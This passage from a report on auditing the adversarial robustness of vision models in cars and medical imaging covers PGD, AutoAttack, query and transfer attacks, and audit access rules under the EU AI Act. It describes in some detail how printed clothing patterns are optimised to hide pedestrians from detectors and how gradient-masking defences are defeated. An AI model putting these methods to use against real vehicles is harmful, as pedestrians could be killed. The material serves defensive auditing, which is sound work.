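AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, reduces that risk by running four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss based on the gaps between the model's raw scores z:

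DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third highest)

AutoAttack combines four attacks. The second uses a ratio of differences between the model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a hundred doesn't change this ratio, so extreme confidence alone doesn't protect a model from the attack. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, which takes roughly 7,000 or more runs of the model per surviving picture in the standard settings. AutoAttack was built for classifiers with limits on pixel changes, so an auditor has to adapt it for a detector that draws boxes. It also isn't tailored to the particular defence being tested.

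Query-only attacks need only black-box access, where the auditor can send inputs and observe outputs. Square Attack, the fourth part of AutoAttack, changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if the model's score for the right answer falls, and then tries another square. HopSkipJump needs only the model's final answer, not its scores. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the answer wrong.

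These methods need many queries. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), Square Attack averaged 2,847 queries against a defended malware detector and succeeded 24.3% of the time, while HopSkipJump averaged 1,923 and succeeded 18.7% of the time. If Square Attack needed as many queries per picture against a camera system that answered ten a second, one picture would take nearly five minutes and 1,000 pictures more than three days. That is feasible on a test bench but not with a moving car, where no two pictures are the same. A query attack may also fail only because it ran out of queries.

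In a transfer attack, the auditor builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the target. This takes almost no queries, but the result depends on how similar the two models are. Wang and colleagues optimised a clothing pattern on a small version of YOLOv5 and tried it on 15 other models. It hid pedestrians from the newer YOLOv8 and YOLO26 about 80% of the time, from a transformer-based detector called RT-DETR 36% of the time, and from one vision-language model 19% of the time. The vision-language model may be more robust, or the pattern may suit a different kind of network. A transfer test can reveal a weakness, but it can't distinguish between these explanations, so a low success rate is poor evidence that the target is robust.

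### Patterns that survive being printed

An ordinary PGD image usually stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from a new angle. To make a pattern that survives this, attackers optimise it over many conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation. In the version that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used, the best pattern is

p̂ = argmax E[P(y | A(x, t, p))]

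where A(x, t, p) is a scene x with the pattern p pasted in after a random transformation t, such as a rotation, a change of size or a distortion. P is the probability that the model gives the answer y that the attacker wants, and E is the average over scenes and transformations. The algorithm begins with a plain grey square or a chosen image, pastes it into a scene, runs the detector, adjusts the pattern to improve the result and moves on to another scene. The researchers used 1,213 training pictures from a simulator. They also added a penalty for straying too far from a picture of a red camellia, so that people would take the result for a flower.

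Wang and colleagues reconstructed 70 real driving scenes in three dimensions and added moving pedestrians, realistic lighting and objects that partly hid the pedestrians. They then optimised the pattern by minimising the sum of three terms. The first is the detector's confidence in the pedestrian. The second, which is the most relevant to emergency braking, penalises differences between consecutive frames so that the detector doesn't briefly recover the person. The third is the pattern's roughness, because printing loses fine detail. In new scenes from the same dataset, the pattern hid pedestrians in 85.0% of cases, compared with 74.5% without the second term and 59.8% without realistic motion. The optimisation ran on one workstation graphics card.

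They also filmed a person walking in the printed pattern. YOLOv5 found the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night. With a rival pattern called AdvReal, it found the person in 94.1% of frames by day. An auditor who had tried only AdvReal would have thought the detector almost immune. The paper's figures call for some caution because two of its other detectors have the same success rates under white-box attack as under transfer from YOLOv5 (68.96% for one and 79.94% for the other). Patterns optimised separately for each detector would be very unlikely to give exactly the same rates as transferred ones, so these "white-box" figures may really be transfer results.

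The clothing pattern's success against YOLOv5 ranged from 60% to 97% across three collections of driving scenes, so an auditor of SMIRK would do better to optimise a pattern on SMIRK's own country roads than to download an existing one. SMIRK's developers generated training and test pictures from 616 movements for each of eight human figures, varying the speed, direction and starting distance. An auditor could replay every movement twice, once with plain clothes and once with the pattern, and compare each pair of results.

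Testing against one type of attack is not enough. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark of 16 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Accuracy based only on each model's worst result was below that of random guessing, even where the average had improved.

### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

A model can withstand PGD because it is robust or because PGD received useless gradients, and the two cases look the same in a table of results. Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of the detector that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. The filter's output changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no gradient to follow. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist.

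*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defences' developers had set. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked pictures, was one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy.

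They used adaptive attacks, which are attacks redesigned to defeat the particular defence under test. For a filter g that leaves the picture nearly unchanged, the attacker runs the filter normally on the way forward but pretends on the way back that it does nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The gradient is slightly inaccurate, but it is good enough over many steps. If the filter changes the picture too much for this to work, the attacker can replace the filter with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

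A defence can still look robust because the attack used to test it wasn't adapted to it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classifying it, to try to remove any adversarial change. With one of them, Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.7% without an attack and 78.8% under white-box PGD, so the attack appeared to have no effect. Accuracy fell to 10.9% when the attackers treated the compression as if it did nothing, and to 1.0% when they used a trained imitation of the compressor. Other compression methods in the paper, which produced more realistic pictures, lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks, so the fault wasn't in compression itself.

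Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that read marks on ballot papers and found that some were so confident that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic reduced their gradients to zero. This made the networks look robust even though nobody had added a defence. The researchers fixed the test with a modified version of the DLR loss, because the standard version needs a third-highest score and these networks produce only two scores, one for each possible reading of a mark. The loss would need a similar modification to test a network that answers only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

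A simple mistake is to stop the attack too early. An attack that takes five steps of 1/255 cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 budget. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed before it stopped improving. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists such weak settings among the common ways to overestimate a defence, along with failing to try an adaptive attack. An auditor can avoid stopping too early by plotting the success rate against the number of steps and adding steps until the curve is flat, preferably from several random starting points.

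Athalye and colleagues also gave five warning signs of hidden gradients, which an auditor can turn into checks:

| Check | What a sound test should show |
|---|---|
| Compare a one-step attack with a many-step attack | The many-step attack succeeds more often |
| Compare a black-box attack with a white-box attack | The white-box attack succeeds more often |
| Remove the budget altogether | The attack always succeeds |
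| Try 100,000 or more random changes within the budget | They find no failures where the gradient attack found none |
| Raise the budget considerably | The success rate rises considerably |

Hyperprior fails the second check. A black-box version of PGD reduced its accuracy to 48.8%, while the white-box version, which uses far more information, did not reduce it at all. An auditor who ran both would have known something was wrong before designing any special attack.

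Some defences that hide gradients can still pass all five checks. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had already written that the signs might not cover every case.

A more direct check is to measure the slope. *DRIFT* (2025) nudges each picture a tiny distance η forwards and backwards in a random direction v and compares the measured slope

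[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

with the slope that the computed gradient predicts. It repeats this for ten directions and three sizes of η, and also checks that the gradients are neither close to zero nor enormous. The auditor needs both parts. With the rounding filter, the computed and measured slopes may agree perfectly because both are zero. Even good results on both parts show only that the gradient is right close to the picture, and PGD can still get stuck further away.

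Adaptive testing also applies to query-only attacks. If a defence adds noise to the model's scores, the attacker can send the same picture many times and average the answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that shifts the scores in a consistently misleading direction, which averaging can't remove. The paper tests the defence with two adaptive attacks and reports the more successful one as its main result. Auditors should do the same, since an attacker would use whichever worked better. The defence withstood both attacks, but a determined attacker might try many others.

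### Simulation, then a closed track

Once an attack works on the model, the auditor has to find out whether it changes what the car does. The auditor can test this in a closed-loop simulation, where the full driving software controls a simulated car and each braking or steering decision changes the next image the software receives. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on and defences of AI in self-driving cars, found that 74.6% of studies had tested only the AI component, and noted that an attack with a 98% success rate against a detector may still not affect the software that tracks objects from frame to frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks in a closed loop, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation until the researchers redesigned them around the whole system.

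An attack that fails in simulation may only be badly designed, so an auditor who gives up after the first failure may pass a vulnerable car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested a camellia T-shirt meant to make a car stop. In ten runs with one simulated pedestrian wearing it, the car never stopped. It still didn't stop when they split the pattern between two pedestrians, with one standing slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. When both pedestrians walked along at about the car's speed and so stayed in view, the car stopped in up to half of the runs.

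Auditors can also use a simulator to inject the error directly, without creating an adversarial pattern. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that works with more than 300 vehicle models. They increased its estimate of the distance to the car in front by amounts that earlier attacks had achieved. With no other protection, every run ended in an accident. Emergency braking prevented 19% of accidents when it relied on the same false distance, and all of them when it used an independent sensor. A simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 40%.

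This method shows what follows if the model fails, but not whether anyone can make it fail. It takes much less work than optimising patterns, and auditors can use it to decide which failures are worth that effort. In SMIRK's case, it would quickly show that the radar, although a separate sensor, doesn't help when a pedestrian is hidden from the camera, because the system rejects radar detections that the camera doesn't confirm.

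Simulations also need runs without an attack. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, the car in front braked suddenly to a stop, and OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs without an attack. An audit that counted crashes only in runs with an attack would have blamed the attack for some that would have happened anyway.

Simulated cameras and roads differ from real ones, so auditors next test with real equipment. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that lets an auditor test the software alone, then connect the car's computer to the simulated world, and finally connect an actual vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware because an attack's effects on a component can disappear in the full system.

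The last stage is a test on a closed track. SMIRK's developers insist that nobody should use it in a real vehicle, so only a carmaker's version would reach this stage. The auditor could put the printed clothes on a soft dummy, move it across the road and drive at it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes a trial of an A4 pattern with a good control. The detector found a person holding a blank sheet with more than 90% confidence, but failed completely when the same person held the pattern in a separate run. However, the car moved at about 7 km/h, the person stood still facing the camera, and filming started 20 metres away, which is too close for a car travelling at 70 km/h to stop. For SMIRK's purposes, the drive would have to start at least 80 metres away, at full speed, with the dummy crossing sideways as well as facing the car. Since track time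 is expensive, the auditor would bring only the few patterns that did best in simulation.

### Recording, repairing and retesting

Auditors must record enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The record should include the exact software version, the threat model and budget, and every attack with its settings and number of steps, including the attacks that failed. For track tests, it should also include the car's speed, the lighting, the distance at which the car began to brake, and the speed at impact. Impact speed matters because a car that hits the dummy at 70 km/h is much more likely to kill a pedestrian than one that hits it at 10 km/h, though both have failed the test.

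If the patterned clothes defeat SMIRK, the developer could train the detector on attacked pictures, stop the second network from rejecting detections, or let the radar alone trigger the brakes at short range. The last two would make ghost braking more likely. The auditor therefore has to repeat the ordinary tests too, including those for SMIRK's requirements to recognise pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and to keep false detections to no more than 0.1% per image.

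Adding protections can make things worse. When Chen and colleagues attacked steering and distance together, the simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver combined with a firmware check on commands and emergency braking prevented only 50% to 52%. They attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver. The firmware check seems at least partly responsible, however, because in their tests the driver and the check without emergency braking prevented only 38%.

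After a repair, the auditor has to optimise a new pattern against the system, not just retest with the old one. The developer may have trained the detector on the old pattern, and a real attacker would make a new one. The auditor also has to check again for hidden gradients, which the repair may have introduced.

### What published audit catalogues require

The most concrete public example comes from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, a 2023 conference paper by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, derives 50 requirements from existing vehicle standards. For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a pass or fail verdict.

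Requirement 7 is that performance stays within "the allowed worst-case error". The researchers tested this on a network they had trained to recognise 43 types of German traffic sign, and set the pass mark at 90% accuracy. The network failed both tests, with about 79% accuracy in simulated heavy rain and about 21% under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3. If the 0.3 refers to the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, it is nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255, so the second failure is not very informative. The researchers present their figures as examples and say that physical attacks are a larger threat and more important to test.

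The "worst case" in Requirement 7 may be rain or an attack, so an auditor could apply the requirement without running an adversarial test. For their first trial, the researchers compared ten uses of AI in vehicles and chose a traffic-sign assistant, which only displays signs to the driver. They rejected collision avoidance, which includes emergency braking, because it would have taken too many resources.

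In a 2022 paper with the German testing association and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, Berghoff and colleagues propose a "certification readiness matrix" for tracking progress in AI auditing. It has a row for each stage of an AI system's life and a column for each property, such as security or traceability. Each cell has a score from 0 to 10 for how well auditors can assess that property at that stage. The team says it assigned the first scores largely by intuition. An auditor can use the matrix to see where methods are immature, but it doesn't prescribe any attack.

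TÜV AUSTRIA has used its catalogue to audit AI systems already in production. Schweighofer and colleagues describe three adversarial requirements. The first is to assess possible routes of attack, which generally includes defining how to measure the size of a change. The second is to assess possible defences and whether they are feasible. The third is to test the model with state-of-the-art attack algorithms suited to it and its use. If the developer has added a defence, the auditor must also assess how much robustness it contributes.

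The white paper is a better basis for a real audit than Requirement 7, because it makes an attack compulsory and gives the defence separate attention. Still, it doesn't set a minimum number of steps or a pass mark for the attack. It acknowledges that defences struggle against attacks designed specifically for them, but doesn't explicitly require such an attack. Under a lenient reading, Hyperprior could have passed with plain PGD. The white paper leaves data poisoning and privacy attacks for later versions. One typical mistake the auditors list from their work is that the developer hasn't considered malicious users at all.

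### Medical images and driving models that read text

The algorithms work much the same way on medical images, but the threat model and budget change. The attacker doesn't need to print anything but has to alter the file somewhere between the scanner and the model, so the attacker is probably an intruder in the hospital's network or an insider who would profit from a false diagnosis. Pixel budgets are therefore quite realistic for medical images, although they are artificial for a car.

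Limits on pixel changes designed for ordinary photographs need recalculating for medical scans. A CT scan typically has 4,096 brightness levels instead of 256, so a limit of 8/255 of the range allows a change of about 128 levels. Radiologists often view the brain through a setting that spreads just 80 levels across the whole range from black to white. A change that nobody would notice in a photograph could therefore make black tissue appear white. A sensible auditor would set the limit within the range that doctors view, then ask radiologists whether they can tell altered scans from originals.

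Auditors also need to check that the test images are independent of the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation sets, so X-rays of the same patients appeared in both. The model partly recognised the patients, and a later version trained with each patient's X-rays kept in a single set performed worse. An adversarial test on the first split would have started from an inflated baseline accuracy.

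If a driving model takes in language as well as images, an attacker can try to mislead it by putting words in the scene. PGD relies on small numerical changes, which can't be made to words, so the auditor has to search through candidate phrases instead, changing a word, running the model and keeping whatever works best. The attack budget limits the length of the text and the size and position of the sign. The model may answer in a sentence that varies from run to run, so the auditor should repeat each test and compare the path the car plans to take rather than the wording.

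Transfer results may not carry over from one kind of attack to another. Wang and colleagues' clothing pattern worked only 19% to 40% of the time on four detectors that take text requests. Text attacks can transfer better. Schweighofer and colleagues cite research in which strings of text computed on small open models also worked on large commercial chatbots. *Auto-ART* finds no single procedure that covers ordinary models, randomised models, AI agents and multimodal models (those that combine inputs such as pictures and text).

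It is also less clear what counts as an error. A driving model should obey some text, such as a temporary sign that closes a road. Most human drivers would also turn round at a convincing fake, so before counting failures, the auditor has to decide which signs the car should have ignored.

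## What must operators give auditors?

The attacks an auditor can run depend on what the companies involved hand over. HopSkipJump needs only a way to send images and read the model's outputs, PGD needs the model's weights, and a track test needs a car. The company that sells the car may not have all of these, because it may have bought the camera and the pedestrian detector from someone else.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out 44 requirements for robustness audits, based on 74 earlier studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. One requirement is a written access policy that lists what the auditor will receive, such as datasets, documentation, source code, logs, internal test results and interfaces to the model. The practitioners strongly supported nearly all the requirements they rated, but nobody has evaluated the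 set in a real audit yet. The table below applies the access policy to adversarial testing and adds physical equipment and permission to attack, which a policy written for software could easily omit.

| What the auditor receives | Tests that need it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | All tests of the model; enough alone for HopSkipJump and for trying out transfer attacks | Provider, or deployer once installed |
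| Output scores | Square Attack and other attacks that watch the model's confidence | Whoever built the model (provider or component supplier) |
| Weights and gradients | PGD, AutoAttack, most adaptive attacks, checks for hidden gradients | Whoever built the model |
| Training and test data | Building a close substitute model; checking that test pictures are new to the model | Whoever built the model; deployer for local data |
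| Exact release build | Any test whose result should apply to the product on sale | Provider, with some firmware from suppliers |
| Sensors and hardware | Printed patterns, bench tests, track tests | Provider and component suppliers |
| Simulator | Closed-loop tests | Provider |
| Safety documents | Choosing the hazards, threat model and budget | Provider; deployer for local procedures |
| Logs | Finding out why a test failed; confirming that it ran as described | Provider for development and testing; deployer for use |
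| Staff time | All tests, especially adaptive attacks | All three |
| Written permission to attack | All tests, especially on live services and networks | Every company whose systems the test touches |

Auditors need permission to attack the system, which is easy to overlook. A query attack sends thousands of odd inputs from one account, so a security team may mistake it for a real attack and block the auditor halfway through. Without permission, the auditor may also be breaking a licence or the law. A useful permission specifies what the auditor may attack, when, and whom to call if something goes wrong. For a hospital scanner, the maker can permit an attack on the model, but only the hospital can permit a test on its network.

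### Provider, deployer and component supplier

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes who can see what when an AI system goes wrong. The company that owns the model has its weights, training data and training settings. A company that deploys someone else's model has the logs and the configuration but not the weights. An outside investigator typically has only inputs and outputs, and needs the owner's cooperation for anything more. In practice, access is often patchier, so an investigator may have the weights without the training data.

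They wrote about investigations after an incident, but the same split affects audits before deployment. The main difference is that the deployer has no logs of real use yet, so an auditor has to rely on the provider's trials to learn what normal inputs look like. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise finds that no single party can see everything. Companies' own teams know the most about how a model works, while outsiders often notice behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests.

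Operators may be unable to give auditors access to components bought from suppliers. Suppose a carmaker buys a sealed camera module with the pedestrian detector already inside. The carmaker is responsible for the brake, but it may have no more access to the detector than the auditor does. After two practitioners raised this issue in their survey comments, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that auditors identify the outside models, data, software and services a system depends on, assess what would happen if one failed or changed, and report how limited access restricts their conclusion. The practitioners never rated this requirement because it came out of the survey.

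The carmaker has the most bargaining power before it signs the purchase contract, so that is the time to ask for audit access. If the supplier refuses to release the weights, it could still run the white-box attacks on its own premises with the auditor present. Some developers, including SMIRK's, have published their detectors' weights, so there is no need to negotiate for them, and withholding them from an auditor would not keep them from attackers.

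### Is query access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need white-box access and outside-the-box access (information such as code, data and internal test results) as well as black-box access. The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. Its main evidence on attack strength is that the dominant attacks on vision systems use gradients and find weaknesses far more effectively than unguided searches do.

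Gradients also save a great deal of work. Suppose an auditor can see a detector's scores but not its weights. The auditor can still estimate the slope for pixel i by nudging that pixel by a tiny amount η and querying the model again:

slopeᵢ ≈ [L(x + ηeᵢ) − L(x)] / η

L is the loss, and eᵢ is a change to pixel i alone. For a picture with 10,000 pixels, one full gradient takes 10,001 queries, and a 100-step attack takes about a million. If the system answers ten queries a second, that is roughly 28 hours for one picture. An auditor with the weights gets the same information from 100 forward and 100 backward passes, which may take seconds. In practice, query attacks save time by measuring the slope in a few random directions, which gives a rougher estimate. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Transfer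 attacks also fit this description because they usually begin with a white-box attack on another model.

White-box access also makes more attacks possible. In a latent-space attack, the auditor changes the activations inside the network instead of the picture. Such an attack could not come through a camera, but it can expose weaknesses that are hard to find by searching through pictures. Casper and colleagues cite several studies of vision models in which resistance to latent-space attacks indicated resistance to ordinary ones.

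Having the weights is less of an advantage when testing models that process text, because text can't change in small numerical steps. Casper and colleagues accept that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with white-box attacks, although the two kinds of attack find different failures. The case for handing over weights is therefore strongest for systems that process images, which include most of those in vehicles.

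A carmaker should give auditors the model's weights because some attackers will have them too. An attacker can buy the car and try to extract the model from its computer. The weights also help auditors make up for having less time than attackers who can only query the model. With the weights, an auditor may find in a week a weakness that those attackers would take a year to find.

Query access also hides which part of a system failed. If SMIRK doesn't brake for a person in patterned clothes, the detector may have missed the person, or the second network may have rejected the picture as unusual. These faults need different repairs, and an auditor who sees only whether the car brakes can't tell them apart.

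Auditors sometimes need more than the model's weights. The attack that finally broke Hyperprior, the defence that compresses pictures, used a trained imitation of the compressor, so an auditor would have to know the compressor was there. The source code or design documents could show this. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors the developer's internal test results, so they can concentrate on attacks the developer hasn't tried.

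Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that query access should be the minimum for any audit. Queries test the actual model. Auditors who see only the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights cannot tell how the finished product behaves, because the same data or design can produce many different models. They compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

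They list several other advantages of query access. It exposes few trade secrets, and auditors can use it before deployment, including to test situations that haven't happened yet. It's also cheaper to organise. The same test works on products with different designs, so an auditor could show the same pictures of patterned clothes to ten carmakers' detectors and compare the results. Auditors usually have to adapt white-box attacks to each detector.

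Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they also argue that query results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

Cen and Alur accept that query access isn't sufficient in every case, and Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what they want audits to find. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. These audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups, and 10,000 random queries will usually estimate such a rate to within about one percentage point. Random sampling is a poor way to find adversarial failures, which may be too rare among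 random inputs to turn up. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about large general-purpose models, whose black-box results depend heavily on how the evaluator searches.

To decide on further access, Cen and Alur suggest stating the claim as a hypothesis and then asking what evidence could test it. For adversarial testing, this approach supports Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need more than query access. Query access is enough to test the claim that a detector finds 93% of pedestrians in ordinary clothes. A single successful query attack can also disprove the claim that no printed pattern can hide a pedestrian, but failed query attacks provide little support for that claim. Failed white-box attacks provide more support, though they still don't prove it.

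### Matching access to confidence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published a proposal in January 2026 that ties access directly to how much confidence an audit can claim. It covers the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, and has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs):

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries and output scores for several versions of a system; some internal information | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
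| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; interviews with staff | Months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

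Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. Only AAL-4 is meant to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors. In January 2026, the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

The scale doesn't apply directly to a pedestrian detector. Full access to the weights appears only at AAL-3 because Brundage and colleagues are thinking of companies with many huge and valuable models, and because that level covers everything the company does. A carmaker can let an auditor attack one small model without opening its whole business to years of inspection. The scale's useful idea for safety-critical products is that the certificate should state the auditor's level of access. Buyers need that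 information because "resisted all attacks" means much less if the auditor could only send queries.

### What EU law lets a notified body see

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page reproduces the part of the AI Act that sets out notified bodies' access rights. The annex's full assessment procedure is for stand-alone systems that need an outside assessor, mainly biometric ones. The Act also applies the main access rights to medical devices and similar products when a notified body takes part. These rights don't apply to power networks or cars, for which the Act requires no notified body.

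The notified body receives the technical documentation with the provider's application. Under point 4.3, it also gets "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, but only where relevant and as far as its tasks require. The provider may give this access remotely, with security safeguards. Point 4.4, which lets the notified body order and run further tests, also lets it demand more evidence.

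Point 4.5 covers the model and is much stricter. The notified body can see the "training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, only if all these conditions are met:

- It needs the access to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- It has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking, and they have proved insufficient.
- It makes a reasoned request.

Even then, EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

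This order of access is almost backwards for adversarial testing. The notified body can get the training data fairly easily, but as Cen and Alur argue, training data can't show how a particular model behaves. The strongest attacks need the model's weights, which the body can get only after trying everything else. On a strict reading, it might have to spend weeks on query attacks before it could ask for the weights to run PGD.

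On a more sensible reading, the body can show fairly quickly that other methods are insufficient. It could ask the provider to run white-box attacks and submit the results, then run a query attack of its own. If the query attack succeeded more often than the white-box attacks, that would be one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of hidden gradients, and a good reason to request the weights. The body could also argue that failed queries can never settle a claim about the worst case. The annex doesn't specify how many other methods are enough, so a provider could still contest the request.

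The annex also doesn't mention simulators, spare sensors or permission to attack a supplier's component. Point 4.4 must imply some access to a working system, since the body can't run tests without one. Under point 5.2, the provider must let the body visit the places where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, and must share all necessary information. That duty is part of checking the provider's quality management, but the body could also use a visit to watch an attack run.

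### Operators' objections

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. A trained detector may represent years of work, and anyone who copies the weights gets most of its value. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as input and output testing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They also expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

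An auditor can attack a model without taking a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run white-box methods on the company's servers while the weights stay there. Another option is to give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing the attack, then run the finished attack on the real model. Neither is perfectly safe, because some combinations of internal values would let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want companies to have a procedure for challenging particular requests, and they consider the design of such interfaces an open research problem.

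The auditor can also work at the company's premises, in a room where everything is checked before it leaves. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Brundage and colleagues compare it to company mergers, in which a "clean team" studies a rival's secrets in a "clean room" and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties add some protection. The remaining risk may be no greater than the risk companies already accept with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

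Secrecy has to protect both the company and the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the test environment to stop the company from watching or influencing the auditor's tests. This matters a great deal for adversarial testing, because a developer who sees the auditor's adversarial pattern can train the model to resist that pattern and little else. They mention a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure hardware to protect both sides, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

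The second objection is that a successful attack is dangerous in itself. If an auditor's report includes a pattern that hides pedestrians, any reader can print the pattern. It may also work on other manufacturers' cars, as Wang and colleagues' transfer tests suggest. Cars already on the road may wait months for a repair.

Auditors can manage this with controlled disclosure, in which they send the working pattern to the provider, warn other companies that use similar models, and publish only a description. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders get a summary while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, get the full report. The summary must still include enough for a reader to judge the test, such as the threat model, the perturbation budget, the auditor's access and the types of attack, none of which would help an attacker much.

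Cost is a weaker argument against white-box access than it may seem, because Brundage and colleagues' estimates are for audits that examine far more than resistance to attack. For a single detector, the computing costs little if the auditor has the weights. The main expenses are the secure room, the lawyers, the engineers who have to explain the system, and the test track. These could still be a serious burden for a small medical device company.

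Companies may also worry about liability. An auditor's attack could damage equipment or interrupt a service, but a contract can limit what the auditor may do and set out who pays. The fear that a bad result will turn up in court after an accident is harder to address. Confidentiality terms may not help, since a court can order disclosure. But a provider of a high-risk system has to test it and document the results anyway, and a company that knew about a weakness and fixed it should be in a better position than one that avoided looking. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

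If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. In an adversarial test, the fairest way to do this is probably to limit the verdict. An auditor who never received the weights can report how well the system withstood query attacks, but shouldn't certify that it resists an attacker who has the weights.

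### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof offers a way to check some results without showing the auditor the model at all. It is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system that uses such proofs in AI audits. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for other steps, and proves that

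C(x, w) = y

where C is the rewritten calculation, x is the auditor's input, w is the secret weights and y is the answer. The auditor can check the proof without learning w.

The proofs take much longer than the calculations they check. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that computing an answer with a very small model of 110 parameters took about five millionths of a second, while proving it took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. For an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, each proof took about 7.8 seconds.

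At that speed, an auditor could make 1,000 adversarial pictures on a substitute model and get proven answers from the real one in just over two hours. A query attack that needed 7,000 queries per picture would take about 630 days for the same number of pictures. The company could run a white-box attack itself and prove only the model's answers on the final pictures, but the auditor wouldn't know whether the attack was strong. A proof that the model scored 95% would be valid even if a weak attack had produced the pictures. A proof could in principle cover every step of the attack, but it would take much more computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave the verification of adversarial robustness to future work.

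The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, and the rounding can introduce relative errors of up to about 0.1%. These errors will rarely affect ordinary pictures, but adversarial examples often sit close to the boundary between two answers, where a small error can change the result.

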